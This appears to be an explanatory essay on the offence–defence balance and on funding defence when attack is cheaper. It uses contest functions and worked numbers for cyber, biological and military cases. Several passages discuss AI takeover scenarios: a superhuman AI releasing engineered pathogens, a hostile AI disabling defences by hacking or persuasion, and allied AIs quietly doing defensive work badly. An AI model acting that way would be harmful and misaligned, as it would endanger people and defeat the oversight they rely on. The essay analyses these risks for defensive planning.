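# Shifting the offence–defence balance toward defence when defence is harder

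## What the offence–defence balance is and what "harder" means

The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to carry out a given kind of attack compared with defending against it, between given actors and for a given aim. The term comes from the study of war between states, where the attack was an invasion and the aim was territory. Writers now also apply it to computer break-ins, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence, and many of them think that in those fields a dollar or an hour spent on attack achieves more than one spent on defence. If they are right, whether defensive spending is worth much depends a good deal on what "harder" means, and people use the word in several ways.

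The usual starting point is "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma", a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. In a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, which frightens its neighbours into arming too. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easy, because attacking is then the best way for a state to protect what it has. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that Jervis's balance covers both how far a given investment goes on each side and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later writers kept only the investment question, which is also the one that matters when deciding whether to fund a defence.

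Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argued that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and listed ten ways that easy conquest leads to war. The simplest is that aggression takes fewer resources and succeeds more often. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that easy conquest might instead make leaders careful, since they could lose everything in a war. Van Evera accepted the logic but replied that very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way. The evidence was three case studies (Europe since 1789, ancient China, the United States since 1789), which is a modest test for so broad a theory. Van Evera also thought that people believe offence has the advantage more often than it does, and that this mistaken belief has done more harm than real offensive advantages have. That is a good reason to measure the balance before accepting a claim that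 attackers are ahead.

### Putting a number on it

Sean Lynn-Jones gave the best-known measure in 1995, as quoted by Garfinkel and Dafoe. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a defending state that has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1. In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

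These sound like the same thing, but they differ in one respect. On Lynn-Jones's definition the ratio is a fixed fact about the conflict, so if $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million must just beat $2 million, and so on up. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what the defender has actually deployed, so it can be 3 at one level of spending and 5 at another. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer the flexible version and loosen it further. Both older definitions treat success as all or nothing, which suits the capture of a capital better than an attempt to disrupt a country's infrastructure through its computers, where an attack may half work. So the analyst first fixes a level of success, say an even chance of breaking in, and then looks for the cheapest attack that reaches it. (A formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests is a contest function.)

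From here on, *cost ratio* means what the attacker must spend to succeed, divided by what the defender has spent:

cost ratio = A(D) / D

where D is the defender's spending and A(D) is the least an attacker must spend to reach the chosen level of success against it. Above 1, the ratio favours defence. Lynn-Jones's example gives 3. Below 1, it favours offence: if $200,000 of attack overcomes $1 million of defence, the ratio is 0.2.

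Papers differ on whether the attacker's or the defender's spending goes on top of the fraction. Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's on top so that a higher number would mean a tilt toward offence, which makes the ratio in the $3 million example one third. Readers comparing papers need to check which version each one uses.

The phrase "offence-dominant" also has two senses. Van Evera held that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he used the phrase for periods when conquest was easier than usual. That might mean a ratio of 1.5 where 3 was normal, which is still above 1. People who say that engineered pandemics favour the attacker usually mean a ratio below 1. In that case defence is *intrinsically harder*, meaning that the attacker stays ahead even when both sides have equal spending and equal skill. The definition includes equal skill because attacks can also succeed through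 the defender's carelessness. If a hospital loses its patient records because nobody installed a two-year-old software update, we learn little from the loss about whether defence is intrinsically harder.

### Whose balance, and for what

Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offence–defence balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Changing any of these can change the balance, so there is no single balance for cyber or for biology.

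The balance depends on the attacker's objective. A thief who wants customer records from any company needs to find only one careless firm, while a spy who wants a particular ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences, however good they are. Even if they use the same tools and have the same skills, the cost ratio could be well below 1 for the thief and well above 1 for the spy. The balance also depends on the defender. Van Evera counted geography, social structure and alliances among the things that set it, along with weapons and doctrine, so the same invading army may face very different odds on a plain and in the mountains.

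The balance also depends on how each side's investment is measured. Garfinkel and Dafoe list three measures: the resources a side spends, the capabilities it fields, and the welfare it gives up. Dollars are the easiest to count. But a small group planning a biological attack may have plenty of money and no trained virologist, and its members may care more about prison than about money, so a cost ratio in dollars would overstate its strength. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that welfare is often the most relevant measure for strategy but is hard to quantify.

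### Cost, coverage and delay

People who say that defence is harder may have any of three different problems in mind.

In one sense, defence is harder when a unit of protection costs more than the unit of attack it cancels. If an interceptor costs three times as much as the missile it destroys, and each missile takes one interceptor, the defender can stop every missile and still run out of money first.

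Coverage can also make defence harder, because the defender must protect every point while the attacker picks one. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border is worth much less than half of a complete wall, because an attacker can simply go to the gap. Their historical case is the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border. The line did not cover the border with Belgium, and Germany's successful plan for the 1940 invasion exploited this gap. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have fared notably better if both sides had spent twice as much. Nobody can test this, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Coverage problems can ease as spending grows, unlike a constant cost disadvantage of the kind interceptors face.

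The last is delay. Some defences cannot exist until the defender knows what the threat is. A vaccine matched to a new virus is the standard case, since its designers need the virus's genetic sequence before they can start. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which some defences must wait for this information and others need not. Within a day of scientists identifying the virus's sequence, a software update lets pocket air testers recognise it, but instructions for making a vaccine are still weeks away. Meanwhile most people do nothing special, because filters and ventilation already clean the air they breathe, whatever is in it. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. Together with the filtering, this pushes the reproduction number (the average number of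 people each infected person infects) below 1, and the outbreak shrinks. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how well filters work.

A defender can face some of these three problems without the others. Copying a software patch costs almost nothing, so cost per machine is no obstacle, but the patch must still reach every machine that an attacker might try, and a programmer can't write it before learning of the flaw. The problems also need different remedies. Cheaper interceptors don't close a gap in a wall, and having enough of last year's vaccine for everyone may not protect people against this year's virus.

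### What the next unit of spending does

A cost ratio describes where the two sides stand, but a funder also needs to know how a little more spending by the defender would affect the attacker. In the notation above, this marginal improvement is the rise in A(D) when D goes up by one unit.

An invented example shows how extra spending on defence can be worthwhile even when the cost ratio stays low. A defender has spent $10 million, and an attacker needs $2 million to succeed, so the cost ratio is 0.2. The defender spends another $1 million on the best protection still available, which raises the attacker's cost to $2.5 million and the ratio to about 0.23. Spending $1 million to impose $500,000 of extra cost looks like a bad bargain if the two sides are rivals with equal budgets, each trying to exhaust the other. However, an attacker who can raise $2 million but not $2.5 million can no longer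 succeed at the chosen level. The extra $1 million was well spent if most of the likely attackers are in that position.

Conversely, a defender with a comfortable ratio of 3 may gain nothing from spending another million, because it keeps strengthening a defence that no one was going to breach.

How much the attacker's requirement matters depends on what attackers actually have. Van Evera made a similar point about armies. If the balance of forces between two states swings from 2 to 1 in one side's favour to 2 to 1 against it, the swing matters little when an attacker needs a 3 to 1 advantage to conquer, because neither side has it before or after. When an attacker needs only 1.5 to 1, the same swing reverses which state can conquer the other.

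Budgets matter for the same reason. Suppose the cost ratio is 0.05, which is very bad for the defender, but a government has spent a hundred times what a small terrorist group can raise. The group would then need five times the money it has, so the government prevents the attack even though defence is intrinsically harder.

The claim to examine is that a defender who remains at a disadvantage per unit can still change the outcome, meaning who attacks, how often attacks succeed, or how much harm they do. This is arithmetically possible, but whether it happens in a real case depends on other facts. Attackers may have enough money to pay the extra half million, they may go after someone else, or the new defence may arrive after the attack. A funder therefore can't conclude that the money would be wasted just because the ratio is below 1, or that anyone will be safer just because the ratio would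 improve.

### Where the idea comes from

The hope of making attack impractical by spreading the means of defence is very old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught defensive warfare to threatened cities.

The modern version begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that the world probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. There are too many independent powers and too little surveillance to enforce a complete ban, at least where the technology needs no rare materials or huge factories. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed *differential technological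 development*: slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against other dangers. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later turned this into advice for governments, philanthropic funders and companies, and identified synthetic biology and AI as promising areas to apply it. Their precedent is climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies over high-emission ones. This shows that deliberate preference can change which technologies advance. It is weaker support for defence against an intelligent opponent, because the climate does not search for weaknesses in a defence.

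Buterin gave the idea a wider audience and a political argument. *My techno-optimism* (2023) appeared a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for unreserved technological progress, as the effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", movement was gaining ground. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but thought that direction matters as well as speed, and called the alternative d/acc, or defensive acceleration. The "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and differential. The essay won praise from people on both sides of the dispute over AI, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, a careers research and advice organisation. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First then opened a programme for founders of defensive companies, with an option to invest $250,000 in each.

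Buterin wants a world that favours defenders partly because it is safer: fewer people die, less wealth is destroyed, and people waste less time on conflict. He also argues that where defence is easy, free and decentralised societies can survive without a strong protector. The examples in *My techno-optimism* are Switzerland and the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, both sheltered by mountains. The open Eurasian steppe is the counterexample. Good defences also reduce the need for intrusive measures. A more secure internet gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and faster vaccines give them less reason to pursue people for spreading disease.

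The historical examples are less persuasive than the reasoning. Buterin picked them to illustrate a point, and a different selection might well suggest another. The defensive advantage in his examples also came from mountains, which no one had to pay for. The examples suggest why a world with easy defence would be pleasant to live in, but they don't show whether a defender who starts behind can make defence easy by spending money. Buterin was hopeful about biology, writing that "a medium amount of funding into bio-defense could make it happen", but he did not say how much "medium" was.

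One can accept the case for defence without accepting decentralisation. Buterin argues for combining them because a central protector may itself be the danger, an argument set out more fully in *d/acc*. For instance, governments funded risky research on viruses, and Buterin thinks such research may have caused the Covid pandemic, though this is disputed. On this view, a defence is poor if it works only while trustworthy people are in charge.

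Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said the world could build all these defences if it had fifty years to prepare, but superintelligent AI might be only a few years off, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin responded by supporting legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Bostrom's original principle already included slowing dangerous technologies, so neither of the idea's two main advocates relies on faster defence alone, at least for AI.

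## How a small gain in defence can change what attackers do

The case for paying for a defence that is intrinsically harder than attack needs five premises.

1. An attacker's chance of success falls as the defender spends more, even when each unit of attack counts for more than each unit of defence.
2. The defender can outspend the likely attackers by enough to make up for much of that disadvantage.
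3. Some attackers weigh the cost of an attempt against its chance of success, and drop the plan when it stops being worthwhile.
4. Attackers who drop the plan don't turn to something equally harmful.
5. The harm avoided is worth more than the defence costs.

If all five conditions hold, defensive spending is worthwhile even for a side that gets less from each unit of spending than the attacker does. The case is weaker if no attacker weighs costs, because defence then deters nobody. It still makes some attacks fail, though, which may justify the spending.

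*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay from The Course Correct that criticises relying on defensive technology, presents a similar case for it: technologies that favour defenders deter potential attackers by keeping attacks costly and hard to carry out. The essay acknowledges that this argument has merit but expresses doubt that such technology will produce "much deterrence at all", mainly because whether states fight depends more on their politics than on their technology. That objection bears on the third premise and is stronger for rival governments than for a gang of thieves.

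### Outspending a fourfold disadvantage

A contest function shows how far money can go. A simple one is

p = kA / (kA + D)

where p is the attacker's chance of success, A is what the attacker spends, D is what the defender spends, and k is the attacker's advantage per unit. If k is 4, one unit of attack offsets four units of defence. With k at 1 this is the Tullock function, which economists first used to study rent-seeking (spending money to win a privilege such as a monopoly). According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), it suits problems like cybersecurity investment, where more money improves the odds gradually. The main alternative is a winner-take-all rule, under which the larger force always wins.

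*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) derives the same formula from a race in which an attacker and a defender both search an AI system for a flaw. Each finds it at a random time, and searching harder makes that time earlier on average. If both find flaws at a rate of 4 a year, they are equally likely to be first. If the defender's rate is 40 instead, the attacker finds the flaw first in 4 cases out of 44.

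Those are also the results for an attacker who spends 1 with a fourfold advantage:

| Defender's budget (D) | Attacker's chance (p) | Fall in p from one more unit of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 13.3 points |
| 4 | 50% | 5.6 points |
| 12 | 25% | 1.5 points |
| 36 | 10% | 0.24 points |
| 40 | 9.1% | 0.20 points |

A defender with 40 units defeats ten attacks in eleven. Yet the cost ratio hasn't moved. For an even chance of success the attacker still needs only a quarter of what the defender spends, so the ratio is 0.25 at every row of the table. The defender is safer because of a larger budget, and that only works while the attacker's budget stays put. (In this formula, growth of both budgets in step changes nothing, though Garfinkel and Dafoe have models in which it does.)

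The last column is less encouraging. The first few units of defence help a great deal, but the fortieth makes almost no difference, at least if all it does is make attacks fail.

A defender can also spend money on lowering k. Halving k from 4 to 2 has the same effect as doubling D, which would take 4 more units for a defender who has 4 and 40 more for one who has 40. Whether k can be changed varies by case. For cyber tools that use AI, *Tipping the Scales* (2025) describes the net advantage as "not predetermined", saying that it will differ between tools and that decisions about research and deployment can shape it.

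### Where attacking stops paying

Suppose the attacker attacks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. If success is worth 10 and an attempt costs 1, then 10p must be greater than 1. The attacker therefore attacks only when p is above 10 per cent, which here means D is below 36.

If a defender with a budget of 35 units adds 2 more, the attacker's chance of success falls from 10.3 to 9.8 per cent. Hardly anyone would notice that half-point drop in a trial of the defence, but the attack now costs more than it is worth, so the attacker does not attack. This is deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unattractive because it will probably fail and needs no threat of punishment. Adding the same 2 units to a budget of 4 lowers the chance from 50 to 40 per cent, but the attacker still expects a profit of 3 and goes ahead. Adding them to a budget of 60 does not change the attacker's decision,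 because the attacker had already given up at a much lower budget.

Spending can be worthwhile even when it is far from the threshold. If a successful attack does harm H, the 2 units added at 4 save a tenth of H, because one more attack in ten fails. The 2 units added at 35 also save about a tenth of H, because they deter an attack that would have succeeded about one time in ten. If the attacker carried on regardless, those 2 units would save only a two-hundredth of H, so nearly all their value comes from crossing the threshold.

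In general, an attacker whose attempt costs A and whose prize is worth V gives up when D reaches k(V − A). In the example, that is 4 × (10 − 1), or 36. An attacker who values success at 5 gives up at 16, and one who values it at 20 gives up at 76. Real defenders face attackers who value success differently, so a rising budget would probably deter them a few at a time. The effect is more gradual than with a single threshold, but it is easier to plan for, because a funder who misjudges one attacker's threshold by a few units may still be near another's.

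The formula also shows that a defender can deter attackers by making success worth less. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker profits for as long as a break-in lasts, so deterrence depends on the rate at which the defender finds flaws multiplied by the rate at which it repairs the damage after a break-in. A defender who doubles the repair rate can deter the attacker with half the discovery rate. In the worked example, halving the prize from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold from 36 to 16 without any change in p.

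What the attacker stands to lose matters just as much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, includes an ending in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that air filtering, rapid detection and better immunity would make killing on that scale unlikely, while conceding that people would still suffer badly. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it.

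If the attacker loses an extra 5 when an attack fails, attacking is worthwhile only while p is above 40 per cent, and the defence needed to deter an attack falls from 36 units to 6. The extra loss won't deter a group that expects to die in the attempt or has nothing anyone can take away.

### Attackers who adjust their effort

So far the attacker has had to spend 1 or nothing. Majumdar and Chavan let the attacker choose how much to spend after seeing the defences, and this changes the picture in two ways. With the prize still at 10 and k still at 4, their formula for the attacker's best effort becomes

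A = (√(40D) − D) / 4

as long as the result is positive. When the defender has 1 unit, the attacker spends about 1.3. When the defender has 10, the attacker spends 2.5. After that the attacker's effort declines, and it reaches zero when the defender has 40. So over part of the range, better defence brings on more attack. The reason is simple enough: a nearly undefended target takes little effort, while a moderately defended one rewards extra work. The attacker's chance of success still falls all the way, from 84 per cent to 50 per cent to nothing.

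The sudden stop also disappears. At 36 units of defence, where the attacker with a fixed outlay gave up, the flexible attacker cuts spending to about 0.5 and keeps a 5 per cent chance of success. A small gain in defence can end attacks abruptly only if an attack has a minimum size. An attacker probably can't make a dangerous pathogen without a complete laboratory, but can send fraudulent emails with very little outlay.

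Whether better defence initially provokes more attack depends on the model. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) defines the "Price of Deterrence" as the defensive effort beyond which a rational attacker mounts no attack, and finds that it depends on the system's initial vulnerability. In its main example, the attacker's effort rises with the defender's at first, peaks at about 3.7 when the defender's is about 6.9, and then falls. In the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), by contrast, the attacker's investment shrinks from the first unit of prevention onward, though it never reaches zero. Prevention therefore reduces harm both by blocking attacks and by making it less worthwhile to build the means of attack. A level of prevention that halves the share of attacks getting through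 also halves the attacker's investment, so the harm falls to a quarter.

The two models give different results because their assumptions differ. In the financial model, prevention reduces the return on every unit the attacker invests by the same fraction, so the attacker never has a reason to respond by investing more. In the model of a race to find a flaw, the attacker can stay ahead by putting in more effort. Neither model is based on records of what attackers did, but the race model seems the safer guide for a defender who is just getting started, because a defender who uses it will be prepared for attackers who may try harder for a while.

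All this assumes that attackers know how strong the defences are. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker observes the defences before choosing. Real attackers have to guess, and one who thinks an attack has a 30 per cent chance of success when the real chance is 5 per cent will go ahead. A defence can deter attackers only if they know about it, though a secret one can still make their attacks fail.

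### When one success is enough

A burglar who succeeds one time in a hundred is a nuisance. A hundred groups, each with one chance in a hundred of starting a catastrophic pandemic, are a different matter. If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with chance p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 attempts has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. Cutting each attempt's chance to 0.1 per cent lowers that to about 10 per cent. The defence with 40 units, which looked good against one attacker, would almost certainly fail at least once against 100 attempts.

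The argument for small gains is weakest here. In the worked example, reducing p to 1 per cent takes 396 units of defence, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,996, about ten times as many. At 0.1 per cent, the defender still faces a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

How quickly the cost of reducing risk rises, though, depends on the formula relating spending to risk. *Security Investment Over Networks with Bounded Rational Agents* (2022) gives two formulas that fit the common assumption that each further unit of security helps less than the one before. In the first, the chance of a successful attack is inversely proportional to total spending, so cutting the chance tenfold takes ten times the budget, much as above. In the second, each unit of spending cuts the chance by the same proportion, so going from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes only half as much spending again. The two can be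 hard to tell apart at ordinary levels of risk. For catastrophic attacks, whether an adequate defence is affordable may depend on which formula holds, and there have been few such attacks to learn from.

The formula that gives the lower cost does fit one common case, layered defence. If one layer stops nine attacks in ten and a second stops nine in ten of the remainder, each cuts the chance of a successful attack tenfold for roughly the same money. But the layers must fail for different reasons, because two filters that miss the same attacks work more like one filter.

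The attempts may not be independent either. If a hundred groups follow the same recipe, and the recipe has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, not the 63 per cent it would be if the attempts were independent. But groups that learn from each other's failures are more likely to succeed than the calculation suggests.

Reducing the number of attempts helps as much as reducing each attempt's chance of success. If 90 of the 100 groups never try, and the other 10 each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to just under 10 per cent. Deterrence can prevent some attempts, but it stops the least determined people first. Anyone who still attacks at odds of 1 per cent either values success at more than a hundred times what they give up by trying or isn't weighing the two.

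An attacker who will accept any odds has no threshold at which they give up, so extra defence works only by making their attempts fail. At 40 units, ten attempts in eleven fail, regardless of the attacker's state of mind. The value of each further unit is the small figure in the right-hand column of the table, multiplied by the harm from a success. Further units soon stop being worth buying if that harm is a theft, but many more may be worth buying if it is a pandemic.

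The remaining option is to find attackers before they act. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", because he thinks hunting needs a dominant power with universal surveillance, and a powerful AI could turn that apparatus against the people it was meant to protect. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is better where there is a choice, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it wouldn't be feasible to give everyone body armour. That seems right when there are many attempts. If the last tenfold cut in p costs more than all the earlier cuts combined, money for investigators may prevent more harm than money for further protection.

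### Whether strength in one field makes up for weakness in another

The computer scientist Wei Dai expects AI to speed up research in every direction, and fears that a single technology that favours offence could cause a catastrophe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin replied that one such field isn't fatal by itself, because fields that favour defence can compensate for it. Cannon made castles useless, for example, but Buterin thinks it is unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favours attackers more today than a thousand years ago.

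The claim is right for some attacks, and we can use arithmetic to work out which, but it is wrong as a general rule. Good cyberdefence doesn't stop a pathogen, and the cannon example doesn't answer that objection. The example is also doubtful as history, since nobody had to defend a city against nuclear missiles a thousand years ago.

Suppose an attacker must break into a laboratory's computers to steal a pathogen's design, and then make and release the pathogen. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has a 25 per cent chance. Better cyberdefence that cuts the chance of a break-in to 5 per cent would lower this to 2.5 per cent, even with no improvement in biodefence. Buterin gives a similar example, in which fixing cybersecurity would "kneecap" every scenario where a superintelligent AI achieves its goals by hacking.

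But suppose the attacker doesn't need the break-in and can choose between a cyberattack and a pathogen, each with a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The same improvement in cyberdefence then achieves nothing, because the attacker picks the pathogen. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* makes this objection about hostile AI, arguing that if the AI wins in any one field sufficient for a takeover, the defences in all the others fail too.

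Averaging across fields or conflicts hides a severe weakness in any one of them. The Course Correct gives the example of an invented country that has an advantage of 3 to 1 against one enemy and a disadvantage of 1 to 50 against another that has biological weapons. The geometric mean is about 1 to 4, and the essay leaves open whether a mean is the right measure. A mean is the wrong measure if either enemy can destroy the country. If the country's advantage over the first enemy rose to 30 to 1, the mean would improve to nearly 1 to 1, but the enemy with biological weapons would be just as dangerous.

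One defence may also depend on another. In his later essay, Buterin says the protection against pathogens holds only if the hostile AI does not control all of the world's physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and has not persuaded people that they needn't defend themselves.

For example, suppose biodefence cuts the chance of a successful attack from 80 to 10 per cent when it works, and the attacker has an even chance of disabling it by hacking. The attack then succeeds 45 per cent of the time. If better cyberdefence cuts the chance of disabling biodefence to 5 per cent, the attack succeeds 13.5 per cent of the time. In this case cyberdefence helps to stop a pathogen, but even perfect cyberdefence can't cut the attack's chance of success below 10 per cent, because that is the chance that remains when biodefence works.

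Abram Demski, replying to Buterin in the same discussion, thought it was a mistake to try to block named routes when the attacker is a superintelligence, because it would probably find a better method than any people could list. Demski added that the most capable AIs in the *AI 2027* scenario are allied with one another, so the defensive technology would have to come from the attacker's side, which could quietly do the work badly. The defender would then no longer control D in the formula. Buterin's hopes depend on other capable AIs being on the defenders' side, and Buterin more or less accepts this by calling for the technology to spread so that no one gets very far ahead.

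### What a judge of a programme has to estimate

Whether the argument holds depends on a few quantities, and a proposal for a defensive programme should give at least a range for each.

- The attacker's advantage per unit, k. If it is 8 and not 4, the threshold in the example moves from 36 to 72, so being wrong by a factor of two doubles the bill. The estimate should cover more than equipment. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* notes, for instance, that defensive AI has to obey laws that a hostile AI can ignore.
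- The defender's budget, counting only money that bears on the attack in question. A government's total spending on health says little about its ability to detect a new pathogen.
- The attackers' budgets, including skills and materials they can't easily buy. When defence is already strong, doubling what an attacker can bring nearly doubles the chance of success: in the example, with 40 units of defence, it goes from 9 to 17 per cent.
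- The number of attackers, and how many attempts each can make. A programme that looks adequate against 10 attempts may be hopeless against 1,000.
- The attackers' motives: what success is worth to them, what failure would cost them, and whether they weigh the two. Without this there is no way to say whether the programme is near a threshold.
- The harm from one success. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender may be right to stop short of deterrence. With the numbers used above, an attacker free to adjust, and almost no defence to begin with, a defender who would lose 40 from a successful attack does best to buy 10 units of defence and live with an even chance of losing. Paying for all 40 units makes sense only when a success would cost at least 80. Most companies are probably right to put up with some attacks on this reasoning, but it gives a government little excuse for putting up with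 a risk of engineered pandemics.

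## How the balance changes as both sides spend more

In the contest function used so far, increasing both budgets by the same proportion doesn't change the balance. In many real conflicts, though, doubling both budgets can help one side a great deal, and the side it helps may change as budgets grow. This matters in practice because better AI tools act rather like a bigger budget for everyone. They let both attackers and defenders find more software flaws, or field more drones, for the same money.

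Garfinkel and Dafoe use two measures to study how the balance changes as both sides spend more. *Ratio-for-success* is the inverse of the cost ratio. *Success-from-a-ratio* is how well the attacker does when the ratio of the two budgets is fixed. It generalises Van Evera's suggestion to ask how likely a determined aggressor is to conquer a state with comparable resources. Both measures can change as spending rises. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result is that, in two quite different kinds of conflict, growth in spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

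### Ten points on a border

One of the two conflicts is an invasion. An army has to break through a border that has N points where it might strike. At any point the attacker needs more than B times the defender's force. An old military rule of thumb puts B at three. There is also a limit, M, on how much force fits at one point, because crowded troops block each other and make an easy target for artillery. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, and no reinforcements arrive during the battle. The defender then does best to spread its force evenly, and the attacker does best to fill as many points as it can to the limit. At each full point, the force that gets through is

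M − B × D/N

or nothing, if that number is negative.

Garfinkel and Dafoe plot the case of ten points, with B at 2 and M at 1. Their formula gives these results:

| Defender's force | Force that gets through if the attacker's army is the same size | Cost ratio for getting one unit through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | no army is large enough |

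When each side has 1 unit, the attacker puts everything at one point and meets a tenth of the defender's army there. At first, larger armies allow larger breakthroughs. But once the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker would need more than one unit at a single point to break through. Only one unit fits there, so extra troops no longer help the attacker.

The military writer Basil Liddell Hart made the same argument in words in 1960, and later analysts used it to estimate how many troops NATO needed against a Soviet invasion. A 1991 model with several dozen parameters has the same pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the pattern with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so the German army had to spread out. Even then, the Allies took heavy losses and Sword Beach became congested. With far larger forces on both sides, Germany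 might have held every plausible beach comfortably. This is a reasonable guess about history, but it doesn't test the model.

### A program with 100 flaws

The other conflict is a search for *zero days*, flaws in software that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix them do not. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that no new flaws appear, and that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left. If there are N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect to hold

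A × (N − D)/N

zero days, with A and D both capped at N.

In a simplified example, a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability x. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which is 100x(1 − x) on average. If the attacker doubles its search effort, it has two chances to find each flaw, and its probability of finding one rises to 1 − (1 − x)².

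| x | Usable flaws, equal effort | Usable flaws, attacker searches twice as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.1 each side finds about ten flaws, mostly different ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that real searches look like this, so defenders rarely find flaws that attackers also find. The attacker is best off at x = 0.5. Beyond that, the attacker keeps finding more flaws, but the defender has already fixed most of them.

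The right-hand column matters most for a defender who is outspent. Doubling the attacker's effort nearly doubles the number of flaws it can use at x = 0.1, but adds nothing noticeable at x = 0.99, because the defender has missed only one flaw and the attacker can't use more than that. Even a thousand times the effort would still yield one. At this point, called *saturation*, the defender has covered nearly everything, so a bigger budget no longer gives the attacker an advantage.

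Finding nearly all flaws may take less extra effort than it seems. If doubling effort works for the defender as it does for the attacker, a search that finds 90 per cent of flaws finds 99 per cent with twice the effort and 99.9 per cent with three times. But one flaw may be enough for an attack. When both sides find 99 per cent of flaws, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of holding at least one usable flaw, and this falls to about 10 per cent only when both find 99.9 per cent. Some attacks need more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero days.

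Defenders at the bottom of the curve still benefit from spending more, because the attacker gains the early advantage only when both sides' spending grows. If the attacker stays at 0.1 and the defender goes from 0.1 to 0.5, usable flaws fall from 9 to 5. The danger is a tool that takes both sides from 0.1 to 0.5 and then stops improving.

Such a tool might also change which flaws people find, because two teams running the same scanner will probably find many of the same ones. The attacker can't use any flaw that both sides find. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-run effect of automated search ambiguous. They expect it to favour defenders decisively in the long run only if defenders come to find a large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

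### Why missiles and drones may differ

Both models have the same cause at work. At low spending the attacker exploits gaps, places where it has put in much more than the defender has. At high spending the defender saturates the attack surface, meaning all the places open to attack, and the gaps close. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern, though it can also arise without them:

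- An attack on a fully defended place fails.
- With enough money, the defender can fully defend every place.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker is likely to be well ahead in at least one place.
- Success in one place gives the attacker something worth having, and failure everywhere gives it nothing.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about defending every place. A ship with unlimited interceptors might in principle fill the sky with them, but they would get in each other's way and destroy one another. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works half the time, and every missile that gets past hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors give 5 hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred give 50, so the attacker gains at every level when both sides grow equally. Two interceptors per missile would halve the hits, so a defender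 who can afford to outspend the attacker still gains.

Defending drones might do better against attacking drones, because they can hover in one region, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers one after another. A big enough swarm might close the airspace around a ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered this plausible but far from certain, and this kind of attack was still speculative when they wrote in 2019.

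The paper leaves pathogens, terrorism and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) for future work, so its result isn't evidence that biodefence gets easier as both sides spend more. Whether it does would depend largely on what counts as a place to defend. Nobody can prepare a vaccine for every pathogen that someone might design, but the number of buildings that would need air filters is finite.

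### New flaws and missing patches

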